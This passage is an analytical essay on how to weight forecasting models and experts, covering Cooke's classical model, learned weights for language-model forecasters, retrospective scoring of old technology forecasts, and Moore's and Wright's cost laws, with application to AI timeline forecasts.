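Wang and colleagues describe several variations. James Stock and Mark Watson made each source's weight inversely proportional to its squared error raised to a power k, where k = 0 gives equal weights. If two sources have squared errors of 1 and 2, the better one gets 59% of the weight at k = 0.5, 67% at k = 1 and 80% at k = 2. Diebold and Shin first drop some forecasts and then shrink the weights of the rest towards equality.

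Bunn's method weights each source by the probability that it will be the most accurate on the next question. The forecaster sets these probabilities by judgment at first and updates them after each result. The method works well when there is little past data, and with no results the forecaster keeps the starting weights. If the starting judgment counts as five earlier wins for each of two sources, and the first source then wins three times in a row, its weight rises from 50% to 8/13, or 62%.

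Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink the weights towards past performance instead of towards equality. One version of their method chooses the weights that minimise

Σwᵢ²(μᵢ − μ̄)² + λΣ(wᵢ − sᵢ)².

Here μᵢ is source i's current forecast, μ̄ is the average forecast, and sᵢ is the weight that source i's past accuracy would earn it. The first part penalises forecasts far from the average, and the second penalises departures from the weights sᵢ. λ sets the balance between the two and is chosen by checking which value worked best on recent outcomes.

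They tested the method on daily Walmart sales, using teams from the fifth Makridakis competition, and on the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For Walmart they used 154 series, with 21 days of history and seven test days. The survey test covered US growth, unemployment and inflation from 2000 to mid-2025, using the 16 quarters before each test quarter. The figures show how much smaller or larger the error was than the simple average's:

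| Weights | Walmart sales, 15 teams | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse to past squared errors | 1.0% smaller | 0.3% larger | 4.2% smaller | 3.7% larger |
| Past errors, one shared correlation | 2.3% smaller | 0.5% larger | 0.4% larger | 2.2% larger |
| Regression without a sum-to-one rule | 166% larger | 72% larger | 67% larger | 43% larger |
| New method | 4.5% smaller | 4.1% smaller | 5.7% smaller | 2.5% smaller |

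Relying on past accuracy alone improved the Walmart forecasts slightly but mostly made the economic survey forecasts worse. Su and colleagues suggest that past performance may be a less reliable guide in the survey because economists enter and leave it. Choosing the single best Walmart team for each series gave an error 13% larger than that of the average forecast. The regression did badly, as expected from the cost formula, because it had about as many coefficients as past observations.

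The new method beat the average in all four columns, but part of its success comes from giving outliers less weight, which is risky for timeline forecasts. If someone without track records applied only the first part of the rule to Epoch's five model-based probabilities for 2050, the whole brain emulation model would get 56% of the weight, because its 25% is closest to the mean, and bio anchors would get 2%. Epoch's staff had given them 3% and 50%, respectively. Su and colleagues designed the method for quantities such as sales, not for probabilities, and they acknowledge that an outlier may reflect valuable private information. Without track records, the rule cannot distinguish such outliers from mistaken ones.

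### Cooke's seed questions

Few experts have a long public record of forecasts. Roger Cooke's classical model gets around this by having the analyst ask each expert perhaps ten or twenty "seed" questions from the same field, before or alongside the real questions. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

For each question an expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has assigned probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell into the four intervals over n questions, the calibration score is

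C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2n Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The second score measures how concentrated the expert's forecasts are:

I = average over questions of Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/rⱼ),

where rⱼ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval j covers. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts measure the range on a logarithmic scale.) An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C falls below a cutoff. The analyst can choose the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions.

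Two hypothetical experts answer 20 questions, each of which has plausible answers from 0 to 100. The cautious expert always gives quantiles of 20, 50 and 80, and the confident one always gives 40, 50 and 60.

| | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration, C | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Informativeness, I | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.19 | 0.007 |
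| Weight without a cutoff | 96% | 4% |

The confident expert is five times as informative, but this has little effect on the weight because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. Eight of the 20 answers fell outside the expert's range, which should have missed only two, giving a calibration score of 0.006. With a cutoff of 5%, the expert would get no weight. With only ten questions and the same proportions of misses, the score would have been 0.10, which is above the cutoff.

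Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies on the seed questions used to set them, according to a 2017 paper on cross-validation by Abigail Colson and Cooke. This proves little, because the weights were calculated from the same answers they were tested on. In a 2008 comment on the method, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to forecast the missing answer. Performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well about one time in five.

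Cooke objected that removing questions one at a time biases the test against performance weights. When the analyst removes a question that an expert got badly wrong, that expert's weight rises for the forecast of that same question. In the example, leaving out one of the confident expert's eight misses triples the calibration score, from 0.006 to 0.019.

Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on Cooke's combined score, which multiplies calibration by informativeness. Chance alone would produce that result about once in a thousand times. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was only about three quarters of that for equal weights. The weights' overall advantage thus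 carried over to new questions, but with worse calibration. Someone whose main worry is false confidence could reasonably keep equal weights on this evidence.

### Learned weights for language models

Language models can answer thousands of forecasting questions, so they provide the long records that human experts lack. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used questions from ForecastBench, which collects forecasts of real events and scores them once the answers are known. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups. Within each group, every model had answered the same set of between 1,006 and 2,969 questions.

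In each group the team identified the model with the best Brier score and asked whether any two of the weaker models could match it together. They learned weights for every pair on a random half of the questions and tested them on the other half. There were 1,121 pairs:

| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs that matched or beat both members | Groups with at least one pair that matched or beat the best model |
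|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned | 28% | 96% | 11 of 16 |
| Linear, equal | 6% | 66% | 8 of 16 |
| Log odds, learned | 7% | 91% | 8 of 16 |
| Log odds, equal | 5% | 61% | 8 of 16 |

The last column is a lenient measure because it counts the pair that did best on the test questions. The figures for all pairs are more informative, and they show learned weights doing better than equal weights, especially with the linear rule. Adding more models helped little. With learned linear weights, the number of successful groups rose from 11 with two models to 12 with three, then fell back to 11 with four or five.

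But the learned "weights" didn't have to add up to one, so the linear rule could also correct probabilities that were too high or too low overall. If two models both tend to say 40% about events that happen 30% of the time, coefficients of 0.375 each turn 40% and 40% into 30%. An ordinary weighted average would leave the forecast at 40%. For the same reason, the log-odds rule can extremize, moving forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating the individual models cannot generally explain their results. Still, the comparison with equal weights combines the benefit of finding the right balance between two models with the benefit of correcting an error they share.

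The correction may be particularly important for financial questions, where learned linear weights did especially well. The best model in each finance group had a Brier score between 0.210 and 0.247, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. In politics, the best scores were between 0.075 and 0.111. Peng and colleagues suggest that the weaker benchmarks in finance left more room for improvement. When the best model is barely better than always answering 50%, a pair can beat it just by getting the general level of its probabilities right.

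The random split also made the test easier than real forecasting, because the training questions came from the same period as the test questions. Some training and test questions were parts of the same compound question, such as whether it will rain in two cities and whether it will rain in only one. The output index shows what can happen when weights learned in one period are used in the next.

### A single distant event

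Learned weights helped when there were many settled questions similar to the target. The language models had roughly 500 to 1,500 training questions per group, and the Walmart teams had three weeks of daily results for each series they forecast. Cooke's experts had far fewer seed questions, but these came from the experts' own field, and his formula needs only each expert's own results. The economic survey's questions were also similar to the target, but the record was short and the panel kept changing, and weights based only on the record were mostly less accurate than equal weights.

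Forecasts of transformative AI have no such record because the milestone has not occurred, and it will occur at most once. According to the penalty formula, learning the best weights for Epoch's five models with a penalty of no more than 5% would take 85 settled forecasts of comparable events. Three or fewer would not be enough to determine the weights.

Short-term AI questions could serve as seeds, but their errors are probably correlated, since one unexpectedly good model can upset a whole year's forecasts. If the errors on 100 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is about as reliable as the average of three independent ones. The questions may also test a different skill, because someone can be very good at predicting next year's benchmark scores without any special insight into how much computation it takes to match a human researcher.

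Scoring models is even harder than scoring people, because some models make no short-term predictions. Bio anchors included projections that people could check within a few years, and the one for algorithmic progress proved far too low. The semi-informative priors model included no comparable projections of technical progress, so a rule that weights models by their known errors would favour it for having fewer predictions that could be checked.

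Correlation between models is easier to deal with, since a forecaster can often see it from how the models work. In Epoch's pool, equal weights give the outside view 60% of the total weight. Giving the inside and outside views half each, split equally among their models, raises the pooled probability for 2050 from 20% to 22.5%. A forecaster can make this adjustment without a track record by judging which models belong together.

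Any further departure from equal weights has to be justified by direct arguments about the models or by how well similar methods did elsewhere. Other technologies provide some evidence of how well they did, because trend extrapolations and expert forecasts made decades ago can now be checked against what happened.

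## Old technology forecasts scored by method and by field

Several studies have checked old forecasts against what happened and compared success rates by forecasting method or by field. They are the closest thing to a track record for families of methods. In the most detailed study, trend extrapolation did best and expert panels did badly, but that ranking depends heavily on which documents the researchers used and what they counted as a success.

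### The Pentagon's baseline

In 2011 the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, checked about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine attributes of such forecasts, including the method, the horizon, the technology area, the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

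A forecast counted as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so any date from 1997 to 2003 counts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites Fye's success rates as 38% to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

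Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group extended the work in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the larger sample. Analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Forecasts from numeric trends again did best, and six of the eight methods did significantly better than a random guess. About half of the assessable forecasts remained unverified. Events that happened usually leave more evidence than events that didn't, so the verified forecasts may have a higher success rate than the full set.

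Fye and colleagues also found that expert sourcing produced the most forecasts whose events had happened, while quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. They concluded that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. If that were true, a forecaster could use experts to estimate the probability that a technology ever arrives, and trends to estimate how that probability is spread over time. But expert sourcing may have produced the most fulfilled forecasts partly because it produced more forecasts, and the next study found the opposite.

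### Sixteen documents and 435 forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up to test whether these results held for long horizons and outside technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 16 documents dating from 1964 to 2000, after the exclusion of a seventeenth that only cited other people's forecasts. They include United Nations projections of population and food, two NASA studies of space, and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. The team extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, judged 761 of them assessable, and established what had happened for 435.

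Old documents rarely state probabilities, so the team used a dictionary to turn words into claims. "Likely" and "should" meant that the event would happen, "soon" meant within one to five years, and "may" meant that the sentence was not a forecast. The team applied the same 30% success rule as before, unless the forecaster had given an explicit range of years.

These are the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts:

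| Method | Successes | Success rate | Event happened | Right time, if it happened | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 52 of 78 | 73% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 25 of 36 | 60% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 63 of 107 | 65% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 64 of 128 | 63% | 6.7 years |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 61 | 16% | 19 of 58 | 53% | 10.1 years |

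(The totals in the fourth column are smaller because Mullins excluded 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years from the statistical analysis. All 12 were failures.)

Here the experts did worst on both questions. Only a third of the events they predicted had happened, compared with two thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends. The experts' events that did happen came an average of about six years earlier than predicted.

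Mullins compared the success rates with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if two methods were equally good. For quantitative trends, the p-value was 0.0001 against expert sourcing and 0.009 against scenarios. It was 0.10 against models and 0.31 against qualitative trends, so the study doesn't show that quantitative trends beat either of those methods.

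The methods differ less clearly in their timing errors. Mullins designed a special test because the data did not meet the assumptions of the usual ones. On that test, quantitative trends were more accurate than experts, scenarios and qualitative trends, but less accurate than models. A standard test in an appendix, run even though its assumptions were not met, showed no significant difference between quantitative trends and any other method.

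Timing errors can also be calculated only for events that happened. A forecast for 1990 that still hasn't come true is left out of these averages, although it was worse than one that came true ten years late. Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late, but this describes only the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had occurred. If those split evenly and the other 187 all counted as too early, about 72% of the 423 would have been too early. That is an upper estimate, because some of the 187 predicted that a situation would continue, and a failed forecast of that type isn't early or late.

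### Did every method beat guessing?

The study's test cannot show that all methods were more accurate than an uninformed guess, though the study lists this as a key finding. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, looked for evidence that it was worse, and counted the method as better if she didn't find enough.

Expert sourcing succeeded 17% of the time in the trimmed sample, below the 21% rate Mullins gave for guessing. It still passed because, with only 58 forecasts, bad luck could easily explain the shortfall (p = 0.30). Methods with fewer forecasts pass more easily by this standard. Source analysis also passed, with one success in eight forecasts.

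The guessing rate is also doubtful. Mullins imagined an event equally likely to occur in any of 59 years and a guess with a horizon of t years. The success window is then 1 + 0.6t years wide, and the chance that the event falls inside it is

(1 + 0.6t) / 59.

Averaging this over horizons from 10 to 36 years gives 25%. Starting at 1 year instead gives 21%, but the study covered only horizons of ten years or more.

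The appendix seems to have used the higher figure, 25%, in places. One of its tables counts nine expert successes out of 61 and gives a p-value of 0.04, which would make experts significantly worse than guessing. Recalculating the p-value gives 0.04 with a rate of 25%, but 0.15 with the stated rate of 21%.

The conclusion changes when the methods are tested in the right direction, with a guessing rate of 25% and the trimmed sample. Quantitative trends clearly beat guessing, and so do models (p ≈ 0.002). Qualitative trends probably do too (p = 0.02). Scenarios are borderline (p ≈ 0.07), and there is no sign that expert sourcing beats guessing.

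The same formula helps with another puzzle. Mullins found no effect of horizon, whereas Fye and colleagues had found a strong one. But the success window widens with the horizon, from seven years for a ten-year forecast to 19 years for a thirty-year one, which makes distant events easier to hit:

| Horizon | Success rate | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 34% | 17% |
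| More than 20 years | 37% | 31% |

The guessing rates are based on an even spread of horizons within each group. Compared with guessing, ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well, and forecasts of more than twenty years did only slightly better. Horizon therefore affected accuracy in Mullins's data as well, but the scoring rule obscured the effect.

This comparison assumes that each event is certain to happen within the imaginary 59 years. If some of the events were never going to happen, a guesser would score below 25% and the forecasters would look better. Muehlhauser did not find the guessing model convincing either.

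### One panel from 1964

Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from one document, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). It was a Delphi study by RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers questionnaires with the aim of reaching a well-informed consensus (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*). About half of the respondents had no connection with RAND.

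The 16% thus comes from one exercise in one year. Forecasts in the same document share assumptions, so their errors are probably correlated. With a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, 60 forecasts carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Fisher's test assumes that all 60 are independent, so its p-value of 0.0001 is far too small for a claim about experts in general.

The panel also had an unusually hard task, because more than 24% of the expert forecasts had horizons of over 35 years. All of those failed. Excluding them would raise the success rate to about 22%, which is still low.

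Some of the failures probably came from how the forecasts were interpreted. In 1964 the panel predicted that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The analysts pointed out that the bazooka had existed since 1942, though the panel presumably meant something newer. The dataset therefore lists the forecast as realized in 1942, an error of 42 years. Mullins excluded it from the statistical tests as an outlier but kept it among the 61. The panel also predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which a judge could reasonably mark right or wrong depending on what counts as a high IQ.

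The 16% is therefore little help in deciding how much weight to give a modern survey of AI researchers, though none of this shows that the experts forecast well. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, however, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found evidence that specialist knowledge can help even at long horizons, at least on one subject. They scored probabilities that forecasters gave in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years, and specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation.

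Mullins also cites earlier research on how to use experts. J. Scott Armstrong found that experts who work out a forecast together do markedly worse than an average of their separate forecasts, which supports pooling over discussion. Robert Carbone and colleagues found that quantitative forecasts became less accurate when experts revised them. Anyone who computes a pooled timeline and then adjusts it by judgment, as the AI Futures modelers did, risks the same loss of accuracy.

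### Three documents behind the best score

The 48% for quantitative trends also comes from only a few documents:

| Document | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| UN, *Growth of the World's Urban and Rural Population* | 17 of 40 | 43% |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization, *Agriculture: Toward 2000* | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Without *Outlook for Space*, a NASA document, the success rate for quantitative trends would be 38%, the same as for models. Success rates vary more within quantitative trends than between quantitative trends and expert sourcing. Judging by the titles, *Outlook for Space* is also the only one of the three documents mainly about technology. The other two are about population and farming, and they provide little evidence of how well a trend in computing power predicts the date of a new invention.

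Of the 435 forecasts, 128 (29%) were about technology. Their success rate was 37%, compared with 41% for demographics and 18% for the economy, the only field that did significantly worse than others. The methods are harder to compare because the mix of fields differs between them. More than half of the economic forecasts used scenarios, so scenarios may have a poor record partly because the economy is hard to forecast.

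Two NASA documents from the 1970s allow a fairer comparison because they cover the same broad subject. *A Forecast of Space Technology*, from 1976, supplied all 37 of the qualitative-trend forecasts, and 15 of them (41%) succeeded. The quantitative forecasts in *Outlook for Space* succeeded 68% of the time. If the forecasts were independent, chance alone would produce such a gap in that direction about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence that measured trends help when the field stays the same. But the analysts noted that it was hard to tell which method each chapter of *A Forecast of Space Technology* used, and that they had excluded many of its forecasts for vague wording.

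Mullins also tried to predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes and concluded that no such model was possible. However, she accepted only models that explained at least 80% of the variation, which is a very high threshold. Her result rules out a formula that reliably predicts which forecasts will come true, but the forecasting method could still have a moderate effect on accuracy.

### Muehlhauser's reasons for doubt

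Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from such studies how far to trust long-range forecasts. In 2019 he wrote for Open Philanthropy that it was difficult to learn much of value from them, and he advised against drawing "major substantive conclusions" from the one he had commissioned.

Some of Muehlhauser's reasons concern the old forecasts themselves. Many are too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the analysts' two sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Hardly any of the forecasters stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, because apparently nobody connected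 with even the most famous exercises ever checked the results.

Scores for old forecasts also lack a baseline. A forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions, and nobody can tell how easy they were without knowing what an ordinary well-informed person would have said at the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his study of political experts by giving each question a fixed set of answers, which predictions taken from old books don't have. For example, if a country's borders could stay the same, expand or contract, a random answer had a one-in-three chance of being right.

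The most serious objection to using these scores to set weights is that methods were not assigned to questions at random. Forecasters extrapolate trends when they have a data series and consult experts when they don't. A higher success rate for trend extrapolation may therefore mean that it is a better method, or that events with a data series are easier to predict. Scoring several methods on the same questions would distinguish these explanations, whereas collecting more old forecasts of the same sort would not. Studies of energy costs have come closer to making that comparison.

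Finally, Muehlhauser thinks the study treated too many forecasts as claims about the first year something would happen. For example, one of the excluded outliers, a 1967 forecast about the labour force in 2000, is recorded as fulfilled in 1968 and therefore wrong by 32 years. If the forecaster meant that a condition would hold in 2000, the first year it held is irrelevant.

Proper tests of trend extrapolation are rare too. Tsai and colleagues searched the literature from 1990 to 2022 and read 327 articles in full. Only 25 met their standards, which included describing the methods and data clearly and testing the forecasts on data not used for fitting. They also write that no method of technology forecasting is generally accepted as the best.

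### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Other studies compare fields instead of methods. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge all of them.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% were. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human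 hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest-rated.

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list of forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. Kahn and Wiener wrote the whole list, so differences between forecasters or methods cannot easily explain this gap.

The list also shows how much overconfidence can hurt a forecast. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with about 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers several readings and leans towards the one in which they expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000. He points to a second list of "less likely" possibilities, for which they suggested even bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities from 17% to 83%, so they presumably gave the items on the main list more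 than 83%.

Suppose the forecasters had given each of the hundred innovations a 92% chance. Since 45% came true, their average Brier penalty would have been 0.47, nearly twice the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. In computing and communication, where 80% came true, the penalty would have been only 0.17. A 92% chance was nearly justified in that field but far too high in most of the others.

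*The Year 2000* is also one of Mullins's 16 documents. She classified its method as scenarios and found 12 successes among 32 forecasts (38%), fairly close to Albright's 45%. But the boundary between methods is not very sharp, since the book's list of innovations was largely the judgment of two well-informed people, which many readers would call expert judgment.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar difference between fields. They collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in about 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a policy book, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts and could give partial credit. Each forecast received at least four ratings.

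The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Category averages were highest for sensing and information collection (0.95) and cyber and electronic warfare (0.94), and lowest for weapons fired at visible targets (0.50). The 38 forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65. The p-value for the difference between these two groups was 0.0044 when scores of 0.5 or more counted as correct, and 0.035 when only scores above 0.5 did.

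The sample exaggerates this gap a little because the physical group includes two pairs of contradictory forecasts. One source predicted that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms, while others predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft and an electromagnetic gun on a gunship. At least two of these four forecasts had to be wrong. Leaving out all four would raise the group's average to between 0.67 and 0.72, still well below 0.87.

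The two studies counted success differently, so the overall score of 0.76 isn't directly comparable with Fye's 14%. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if any developed country had a qualified system, a product for sale or even an experimental system in use by 2020, no matter how early it arrived. Under the 30% rule, a technology that was forecast in 1996 to arrive in 2020 would have had to arrive no earlier than about 2013. But Kott and Perconti also made their test stricter by removing the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction.

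They compare their result with a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, who checked 18 predictions about mental health care thirty years after a panel made them. Together, the long-range results look like this:

| Study | Subject | What counted as right | Share right or average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, horizons over 10 years | Technology | Arrival within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
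| Mullins, technology only | Technology | Arrival within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
| Albright | Technology | Good average rating from a panel | 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Mental health care | Correct on whether it would happen | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology | In existence by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the range in success rates probably comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Rates are lowest in the studies that required a date within a window and highest in those that counted only whether something had arrived. The first two rows use the same rule but still differ by a factor of more than two, presumably because the documents differ. Success rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly, and a forecaster who wants to turn them into weights should take them all from the same study.

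### Why computing was easier

Albright attributes the good record of computing forecasts to sustained trends. In 1967 the capabilities of computer and communication technologies were already rising and their costs falling, and both trends continued. Falling costs also let more people experiment, and their contributions help sustain the trend. Albright recommends that forecasters look for the same pattern in other technologies. Kott and Perconti found the same contrast in their own data but thought the reasons were far from obvious.

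Dates are easier to forecast accurately in fields where performance improves quickly. Suppose a forecaster thinks an application needs only half the performance it actually requires. If performance doubles every two years, the application arrives two years late, but if performance grows by 2% a year, it arrives 35 years late. Scoring forecasts by their dates therefore favours fast-moving fields, even if forecasters in those fields understand their subject no better.

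This also suggests that method and field partly overlap. Quantitative extrapolation needs a measured series, and informed judgment also does well in fields with long, steady series, as Kahn and Wiener's list shows. Fye and colleagues found no significant effect of technology area in their main analysis, but they observed that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, and said their data did not explain why. Given the NASA comparison, extrapolating trends probably improves accuracy somewhat, but the raw gap of 48% to 16% overstates the effect.

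A fast trend helps in forecasting AI timelines, but only to a limited extent. Cotra projected that affordable computation would grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the amount required would shift the date by only two and a half years. But her six anchors for that amount differed by many factors of ten. Forecasts about computing can also fail when it is unclear what level of performance is enough, as with the 1964 panel's "high-IQ machines".

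Computing's good record may also be partly due to easier questions. "Pervasive business use of computers" is broad enough to have come true in many different futures, while hibernation for months is specific and radical. Without a poll of informed people from 1967, nobody can say how much of the 80% came from easy questions.

### The technologies nobody forecast

All of these success rates measure the share of listed predictions that came true, so they leave out technologies that arrived without being predicted. If a forecaster names ten inventions and eight arrive, the success rate is 80%. But if forty equally important inventions arrived in that period, the forecaster foresaw only a fifth of them. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation of their own study and of the field, because failing to foresee a weapon can hurt an army as much as expecting one that never arrives.

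Someone forecasting a single named milestone needs to know how often predictions that something will not happen before a certain date turn out to be wrong. The old documents provide almost no evidence on this. Mullins found no such negative forecasts in her dataset, and Kott and Perconti's sample contains only a few, such as those about lasers and electromagnetic guns.

A timeline forecast gives both a chance that a technology will arrive by a given date and a chance that it won't. The semi-informative priors model's 11% chance of transformative AI by 2050 implies an 89% chance that it will not arrive by then. The studies of old forecasts scored predictions that a technology was coming, and those predictions were often wrong, especially outside computing. The studies do not show whether the sceptics of the time were more accurate, because hardly anyone has collected and scored the sceptics'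 predictions.

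## Energy and industrial costs: trend formulas against experts

Costs test forecasting methods more cleanly than arrival dates do. Companies and governments record the price of solar panels per watt and aluminium per tonne every year, so researchers can score a forecast by how far it missed, without arguing about whether an event happened. They can also compare several methods on the same cost from the same starting year. If trend extrapolation does best, it can't be because forecasters used it only on easier questions.

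### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the initial cost and μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, so μ is negative if the cost is falling.

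Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, the cost depends on experience instead of time. It falls by a fixed fraction, the learning rate, with each doubling of cumulative production x:

p(x) = p₀(x/x₀)^(−w), with a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−w)

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of solar modules at $0.82 per watt in 2013, when it had been falling about 10% a year since 1980. Extending that trend to 2030 with Moore's law (μ = −0.10) gives 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15 per watt.

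Wright's law needs two more inputs. Suppose the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production doubles every two and a quarter years. Production then doubles 7.6 times by 2030, and the forecast is 0.82 × 0.8^7.6, again $0.15. If production doubled half as often, Wright's law would give $0.35, while the Moore's law forecast would stay at $0.15.

### Sixty-two technologies and six formulas

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the cost and production records of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years. For each technology, the team fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, forecast the later years, and repeated this from other dates. They measured errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as much as a forecast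 of half the true cost.

| Formula | What the cost depends on | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse, mainly at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
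| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | So erratic that the team dropped it from the ranking |

The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is typical of a formula with too many adjustable parts for the data.

Wright's law was the most accurate by only a narrow margin, and the test gave it an advantage. It forecasts the cost at a given level of cumulative production, and the hindcasts used the production that actually followed. Someone making a real forecast would also have to predict production, which adds another source of error.

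The two laws performed similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = −wg. The economist Sahal pointed this out earlier, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed it in their data.

Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice of formula mattered little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports that the two laws' errors nearly always have the same sign and a similar size. Pooling their forecasts therefore gains very little. If the errors were equally large and had a correlation of 0.9, averaging the two forecasts would cut the error variance by only 5% compared with using either alone.

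### How the error grows with the horizon

A forecaster also needs to know how far a trend can be trusted. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm changes by the average amount μ plus a random shock n(t), which has a standard deviation of K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price this year, the whole future path moves up. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the logarithms instead treats the shortage as a temporary deviation.

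To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest cost and extend it at the average rate of the past m years. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend. With five years of data, the two terms are equal at a five-year horizon. At twenty years, the trend error contributes four times as much as the shocks.

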